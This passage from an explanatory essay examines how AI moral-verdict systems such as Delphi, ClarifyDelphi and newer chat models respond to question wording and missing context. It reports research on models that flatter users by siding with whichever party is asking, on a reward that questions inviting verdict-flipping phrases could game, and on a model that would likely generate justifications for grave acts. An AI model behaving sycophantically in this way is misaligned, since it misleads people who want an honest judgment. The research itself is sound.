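Some newer models had a bias that reversing the question did not reveal. On that test, GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a bias of only −0.08, which could easily be zero. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and varied which label meant what. Luna now favoured the answer that affirmed the question, whatever its label or position, with a strength of 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same tendency, at 0.26 and 0.32 in its two configurations.

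More reasoning reduced some biases. It moved Sonnet 4.5's overall bias towards zero by 0.70 and Opus 5's by 0.28, and at maximum reasoning every measured bias in Opus 5 was small. Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22. All 23 configurations had at least one measurable bias, and Huang found that neither a model's release date nor its size predicted which biases it had or how large they were.

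The biases mattered most in close cases. Huang also had each model rate both courses of action on numerical scales, which gave a score $\theta$ from −1 to 1 for how far it favoured one over the other. A simple model of the yes/no answers is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where $m$ is the push from the form of the question and $s$ is how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other. The sign of $m$ depends on which way the question runs. If $m$ and $s$ are both 0.2 and the model has no preference ($\theta = 0$), the two forms of the question give probabilities of 73% and 27%. If it clearly favours one course ($\theta = 0.8$), they give 99% and 95%, and hardly anyone would notice the push.

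Huang's most encouraging result came from letting the models state a decision in their own words. Two other models read the replies and recorded the course chosen in each. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the 23,035 replies, they agreed with each other 99.3% of the time, and the recorded decisions fitted the numerical ratings well. Free text seems to work well when the prompt clearly asks for a decision. Huang's models had to choose between two stated courses, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who had trouble with free-form replies, gave theirs a Reddit post with no question about blame except the narrator's own.

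### What can be compared with Delphi

These studies show that later models are still brittle, but not whether they are less brittle than Delphi. Nobody calculated a flip rate for Delphi's public demo, and the later tests changed different things.

| | Delphi's public demo | Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Huang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Usually a sentence or less | Posts of at least 1,000 characters | Fixed stories |
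| Subject | Anything, from pancakes to genocide | Everyday quarrels | Established moral dilemmas |
| What changed | Phrases that visitors chose | Eleven planned edits, or the protocol | Question and answer format |
| Newest models | Delphi | Spring 2025 | 2026 |

The 7.5% flip rate for surface edits is weak evidence about short scenarios because the Reddit posts were much longer. In "performing genocide if it creates jobs", the added phrase makes up four of the six words. An irrelevant sentence in the Reddit study had at most 20 tokens, less than a tenth of even the shortest post. A model could ignore such a sentence because the rest of the post was so much longer, and still react strongly to the same words in a one-line scenario.

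The later models also flipped on closer cases than Delphi did. Delphi approved of genocide, whereas the later models' verdicts were least stable on quarrels with no obvious culprit and dilemmas on which they had no strong preference. People's judgments of hard dilemmas change with the wording too. If later models are brittle only in close cases, that is a real improvement. But the researchers mostly chose cases on which people disagree, so they had little chance of finding a model that excused something plainly terrible.

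None of these studies tested whether GPT-5.6 Luna would approve of genocide because it created jobs, though it would be surprising if it did. A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers can still request Delphi's model by e-mail, so they could give it and several current models the same grave and minor acts, with and without the phrases that visitors found. They would need to use one fixed set of answers, repeat every question to measure the noise, and include phrases that aren't well known, since developers may have trained newer models on the published examples.

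## Can the missing detail be supplied?

People who take a middle view accept that a short scenario leaves out facts that matter, but they think a system can learn to notice when such a fact is missing instead of guessing it. Even a model that never changed its verdict for a bad reason would have to judge the case of Ann's borrowed book without knowing that Ben stole it. It could, however, ask whose book it is, or answer "yes, unless the book isn't Ben's".

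### Why a question may be better than a verdict

A conditional verdict states the facts on which the answer depends. "Give it back to Ben if it's his, and to the library if he stole it" is right for both Ann and ordinary borrowers, whereas "it's good" is wrong for Ann. Particularists would point out that a conditional verdict still judges a type of act rather than a particular case, but the person asking knows the case and can pick the half that applies.

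Conditional verdicts soon become unwieldy, because five yes-or-no facts produce 32 combinations. Five questions are enough to find out which combination applies. Asking questions also partly answers the claim that nobody can list the relevant features beforehand, because a system can choose each question based on the scenario and the answers so far.

Not every gap deserves a question. Let $p$ be the probability that an unstated fact would reverse the verdict, $L$ the cost of a wrong verdict, and $c$ the cost of bothering the user. Asking is worthwhile when

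$$pL > c$$

If one lent book in a hundred is stolen, and a wrong verdict is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary question, then $pL$ is only a fifth of $c$, so the system should answer without asking, even though Ann will get the wrong verdict. If someone asks about leaving a drunk friend to sleep it off, the system should ask whether the friend will wake up, because the unusual case could be fatal. For "torturing babies just for fun", $p$ is practically zero and a question would be absurd.

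### How ClarifyDelphi learned to ask

Some of Delphi's developers built a system that asks questions. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, started from the idea that the best question is one whose possible answers lead to very different verdicts. They trained the system by reinforcement learning, which means that it tried out questions and received a numerical reward for each. One round of training goes like this:

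1. A language model reads a situation, such as "offering someone a cup of coffee", and writes a question. It has already practised on questions that crowdworkers wrote, five for each of 6,425 situations.
2. A second model imagines two answers. One should strengthen the usual judgment of the act, and the other should weaken it. A filter removes answers that contradict the situation or add nothing to it.
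3. A third model merges the situation, the question and each answer into a single sentence.
4. A smaller version of Delphi judges both sentences, giving probabilities for "bad", "ok" and "good".
5. The reward is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and training makes questions with high rewards more likely.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P_w(j)\log\frac{P_w(j)}{M(j)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P_s(j)\log\frac{P_s(j)}{M(j)}$$

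Here $P_w$ and $P_s$ are Delphi's probabilities after the weakening and the strengthening answer, $j$ runs over the three judgments, and $M$ is the average of $P_w$ and $P_s$. With natural logarithms, the reward is 0 if both answers lead to the same probabilities and about 0.69 if they lead to completely different verdicts.

Pyatkin and colleagues compare two questions about the coffee. The probabilities below are invented, in the order bad, ok, good.

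| Question | After the weakening answer | After the strengthening answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did you offer it to? | A toddler: 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | A colleague: 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | 0.40 |
| When did you offer it? | In the evening: 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | In the morning: 0.05, 0.30, 0.65 | 0.005 |

After training, a real user supplies the answers. The system merges each answer into the scenario, and Delphi judges the new version. Pyatkin and colleagues stopped after three turns because the merged sentences started to get worse, and they found that the first two questions usually covered the most important context.

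### How good the questions were

Crowdworkers rated questions about 500 new situations. The researchers dropped questions that at least two raters found irrelevant or uninformative, which left at least 448 for every method. Raters then judged each situation and said whether they could think of an answer to the question that would change their mind, and one that would make them more certain. A score of 1 means that they always could. The last column gives the share of imagined answers that flipped Delphi's verdict.

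| Method | Change of mind | More certain | Both | Delphi flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 25% |
| Always asks "why" | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 22% |
| Writes many questions, picks the one with the highest reward | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 33% |
| Same question writer without the reward | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 21% |

ClarifyDelphi did best with the human raters, but its lead over a system that always asked "why" was small, so people's reasons for acting evidently matter in many situations. The scores below one half are partly due to situations where no sensible answer would change most people's minds, such as "trying to poison your child", an example from the crowdworkers' instructions.

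The third method flipped Delphi's verdict most often, but human raters could think of a mind-changing answer less often than with ClarifyDelphi. So some of the answers that changed Delphi's verdict probably didn't matter much to people. The reward measures changes in Delphi's output, and "if it makes everyone happy" changed it a great deal, so a question that invited this phrase could earn a high reward. Pyatkin and colleagues warn that relying too much on Delphi's probabilities could pass on its errors.

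The reward also leaves out $p$, the probability that the verdict-changing answer is true, so it is as high for a question about a remote possibility as for one about a common circumstance. For "being a snitch", the answer model generated the possibility that snitching would save someone's life, which would matter but is usually not the case.

The published sample questions vary in usefulness. "Exterminating pests on your property" led to the useful question "What kind of pests?", but "being careful when opening your car door in a parking lot" led to "Are you aware of what is inside your car?". For "stealing money from your parents", the first question was how the user stole it, and the second, after the reply that it came from their wallet, was how much they stole. Neither question was about why the user needed the money.

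### Collecting the circumstances in advance

Another way to supply missing detail is to generate circumstances that would change a judgment. In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to generate such circumstances for everyday acts and explain why each one changes the judgment. Setting a fire becomes more acceptable "at a BBQ" and less acceptable "to get revenge". Circumstances can also combine. Camping would normally make a fire more acceptable, but the dry grass makes it dangerous "when you're camping in a field of dry grass".

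The researchers took the acts from Social Chemistry, the main source of Delphi's training examples. GPT-3 wrote 212,000 contexts with explanations for 60,000 acts. Many were poor, so the researchers trained a second model, the critic, to imitate human ratings of quality. Filtering with the critic cut the collection to 85,000. The researchers trained a much smaller language model on these and had it write up to ten contexts in each direction for new acts. The critic removed the bad ones, and another program removed those that repeated each other. The researchers then retrained the small model on the result and repeated the cycle.

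The final dataset has 578,000 contexts for 115,000 acts, each with an explanation. Human raters accepted 85.9% of the contexts in a sample of 1,000. If the sample is representative, roughly 80,000 contexts are faulty. Common errors included trivial details, such as adding "while in a relationship" to staying up all night, and contexts that shifted the judgment in the wrong direction.

Raters accepted 71% of the first-choice contexts from a model trained on this dataset, compared with 56% of GPT-3's. Rao and colleagues also report that the model scored higher than GPT-4 (0.86 compared with 0.77), but those scores came from the same critic that had selected the model's training data, which gave the model an advantage.

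Most of these contexts shift a judgment, but not necessarily enough to reverse it. Raters marked whether each valid context changed the morality of the act slightly or significantly. Judging by the published scores, about 41% of the model's contexts changed it significantly and 30% slightly. Even after a significant change, a bad act could still be bad, though less so.

A system could turn such contexts into conditional verdicts, for instance that a fire is fine at a barbecue but wrong in dry grass. This is dangerous for grave acts. The model learned to produce contexts that make an act more or less acceptable, depending on the prompt, so it would probably answer a request for a context that makes genocide more acceptable. Rao and colleagues note that perhaps no reasonable context justifies genocide, and they left such cases for later work. They also state that nobody should use the dataset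 or the models as direct moral advice.

*Morality is Contextual* (2025) uses people's judgments, rather than a model's suggestions, to find which contexts matter. The researchers wrote 300 scenarios, 50 for each act, and selected 60 about killing, breaking the law and deceiving. These cover far fewer acts than the 115,000 in the generated dataset.

### Whether newer models ask

Chat models can name missing facts when told to. In Kilov, Hendy and colleagues' first experiment, which used published cases, assessors compared how well models and people identified further information that might be relevant. Four of the six models did significantly better than people, and the other two did about as well. The advantage was small. DeepSeek had the highest score, 0.22, which means that assessors would prefer its list to the human one about 55% of the time.

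Those models had an explicit instruction to list what was missing. A person describing a quarrel gives no such instruction, and the model may answer straight away. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva write that chat models "cannot interrogate missing context" and judge dilemmas as presented. This is true of their experiment, where each model got one post and one chance to reply. It is too strong as a general claim, because chat models can ask questions in an ordinary conversation. But the models in the experiment hardly ever chose the verdict "missing information" when the protocol offered it.

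Other protocols produce the opposite behaviour. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) let models pass a decision on rather than make it. On dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a collection about whom a self-driving car should spare, six models passed on 68% to 100% of decisions. An extra hint made little difference for most of them. The paper interprets this as appropriate uncertainty about questions that have no correct answer.

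But escalating every decision doesn't show that a model can tell when information is missing. Mistral Small 24B escalated 100% of the dilemmas without the hint and 98.2% with it. Moral Machine dilemmas also state who will die under each option, so the difficulty lies in the choice itself, and asking for more information might not help.

Tests that require a verdict can't reward a model for asking a good question about missing details. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which compares ways of prompting models for moral judgments, requires an answer of "Acceptable" or "Unacceptable" for scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, along with a confidence score. It also allows "Info" as an answer for the longer disputes in Scruples. A model that is unsure about a short scenario can report low confidence, but the user can't learn from the score which fact would settle the matter.

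A more direct test would use groups of three scenarios. The first leaves out a decisive fact, and the other two supply it in opposite ways. A good system would ask about the fact in the first scenario and give different verdicts on the other two without asking. A system that always or never asks would fail.

### Knowing what to ask about

To ask whether Ben owns the book, a system must already treat ownership as relevant. Critics can therefore argue that asking questions only moves the difficulty from judging the scenario to choosing what to ask. A system that is bad at identifying relevant facts will ask poor questions and then judge a longer scenario that still lacks the important fact.

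This is a fair objection to the view that asking removes the need for moral understanding. It doesn't count against asking itself, because knowing that ownership can matter is much easier than knowing who owns a particular book. A model can learn the general point from text, but only the user can say who owns the book.

Even people vary in what they ask. Pyatkin and colleagues found that two or more of the five crowdworkers wrote exactly the same question for only 10% of situations. Many of the questions differed only in wording. For "tipping people decently", three of the five asked in some way about the quality of the service, while another asked whether the user could afford to tip. Both questions are sensible, so a system doesn't have to find the one correct question to be useful.

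Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* is much more optimistic about current models. It argues that they appear to have the moral perception that once seemed out of reach and are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. For the best evidence, it recommends giving a moral problem to one of the strongest models. This is a reasonable way to find out that older examples are out of date but a poor way to detect omissions, because a user who hasn't realised that a fact matters is unlikely to notice that the model didn't ask about it.

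### Who supplies the facts

Asking also gives the user another chance to write the phrase that led Delphi to the wrong verdict. Suppose a user enters "having a few beers while driving" and the system asks whether anybody could get hurt. If the user answers "no, it hurts no-one", ClarifyDelphi's method merges the answer into the scenario and sends it back to Delphi. The merged sentence is almost identical to the one Delphi approved of in 2021, so a system that asks questions still has to judge whether the answers are credible.

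Tests with simulated users tend to hide this problem. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tested how models resolve ambiguous, non-moral requests, using a program in place of a human user. The program could answer only from a fixed set of preferences for the intended meaning. The researchers acknowledge that real users are more varied and less predictable. Unlike the program, someone who wants to hear that they did nothing wrong also has a motive to leave things out.

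Conversation may bias a model towards the user. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) divided Reddit posts about social conflicts into parts and gave them to seven open models one part at a time. In one setting the models only read the evidence, and in the other they talked with a simulated poster who was neutral, conceded fault or defended their actions. The facts stayed the same, but the models showed a persistent bias towards the poster when they talked with them.

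The poster's style affected the replies more than the final verdict. Posters who conceded fault got more reassurance, and those who defended themselves got more sympathy relative to the other party. Whatever the style, the models played down the other party's reaction. The models had 3 to 70 billion parameters and came from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so the bias may be larger or smaller in current systems. The result still matters for the middle view, because asking a question turns a single verdict into a conversation.

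Some models support both sides of the same conflict, siding with whichever party is the user. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this moral sycophancy. Better questions might reduce it if they brought out the other person's point of view, but the answers would still come from the user. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that the eight models it tested also gave the same content different weight depending on who had supposedly said it. A model may therefore give a fact more or less weight when it is obtained by asking than it would have if the fact had been in the original scenario.

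### Text and virtual reality

Some context may be hard to put into words. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016), a virtual reality experiment cited by Talat and colleagues, used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a large person off a bridge would stop a trolley from killing five others.

Half of the participants read the dilemma among nine others. They said whether pushing was morally acceptable and then whether they would do it. The other half wore a headset and stood on a virtual footbridge behind the large person. They had ten seconds to push with a joystick or do nothing. The first study used 40 psychology students and the second used 60 members of the public.

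| Response | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Text: pushing is acceptable | 20% | 10% |
| Text: "I would do it" | 10% | 10% |
| Virtual reality: pushed | 70% | 63% |

The groups were small, with 20 people in each half of the first study and 30 in the second, but the difference is very large and appeared twice. In a test with another 40 people, answering written dilemmas with a joystick made no difference. Experience with video games didn't predict who pushed, and most of those who pushed did so before the virtual victims started shouting.

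The two versions also differed in what they told people. The text stated that the large stranger would die and the five workers would be saved. In virtual reality, a voice suggested pushing him "if you want to save the people" and did not mention that he would die. Francis and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn attention to the rescue, but argue that participants could see what pushing would do. The voice was also, in effect, advice from a bystander, which the written version lacked.

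Francis and colleagues conclude that moral judgment and moral action can differ. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a later review, also presents the experiment as evidence of this difference, but notes that studies in this area conflict. The experiment changed both the medium and the task, because people who read the text gave an opinion while people in virtual reality acted. Nobody watched the virtual scene and then judged whether pushing was acceptable.

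The missing group, people who only watched the scene, would help separate the two explanations. If most of them called pushing acceptable, the text would seem to have left out something that affects judgment. If they condemned it as often as readers did, acting would seem to differ from judging. Readers' answers about what they would do don't show which explanation is right, because they are predictions made in a quiet room.

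So the experiment shows that the text poorly predicted what people did on a virtual footbridge, which a verdict system isn't meant to predict. A better argument that written scenarios mislead is probably that they rarely include details like a tone of voice that turns an insult into a joke. The system can recover some of this by asking a question such as "Were you both laughing?", though the answer is again in the user's words.

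### Advisers and courts

Defenders of verdict systems can reply that people also judge from other people's accounts. A friend who gives advice about a quarrel usually didn't see it, and a judge or jury almost never saw the crime. If an account were never enough for a sound judgment, nobody could advise a friend or decide a case.

The reply shows that a judge need not have been present, but friends and courts don't normally work from one sentence. A friend may know that the person telling the story exaggerates, or may ask what the other person would say. Courts have formal procedures for dealing with one-sided accounts, such as hearing the opposing party, letting each side question the other's witnesses, demanding documents and postponing a decision until more evidence arrives. In many cases they also have to give reasons, which a higher court can review.

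Delphi could do none of this, but a chat model can do much of what a friend does. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared live advice from a language model with that from another person on decisions such as how generously to donate. Participants preferred the model's advice, but neither kind of adviser changed what they did when their choices had real consequences. Their preference is also not evidence that the model found out the right facts.

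A chat model still usually receives only one party's account. If Ann reports that Ben stole the book, the model can prompt her to explain how she knows, but it can't get an account from Ben, who may have bought the book at the library's annual sale.
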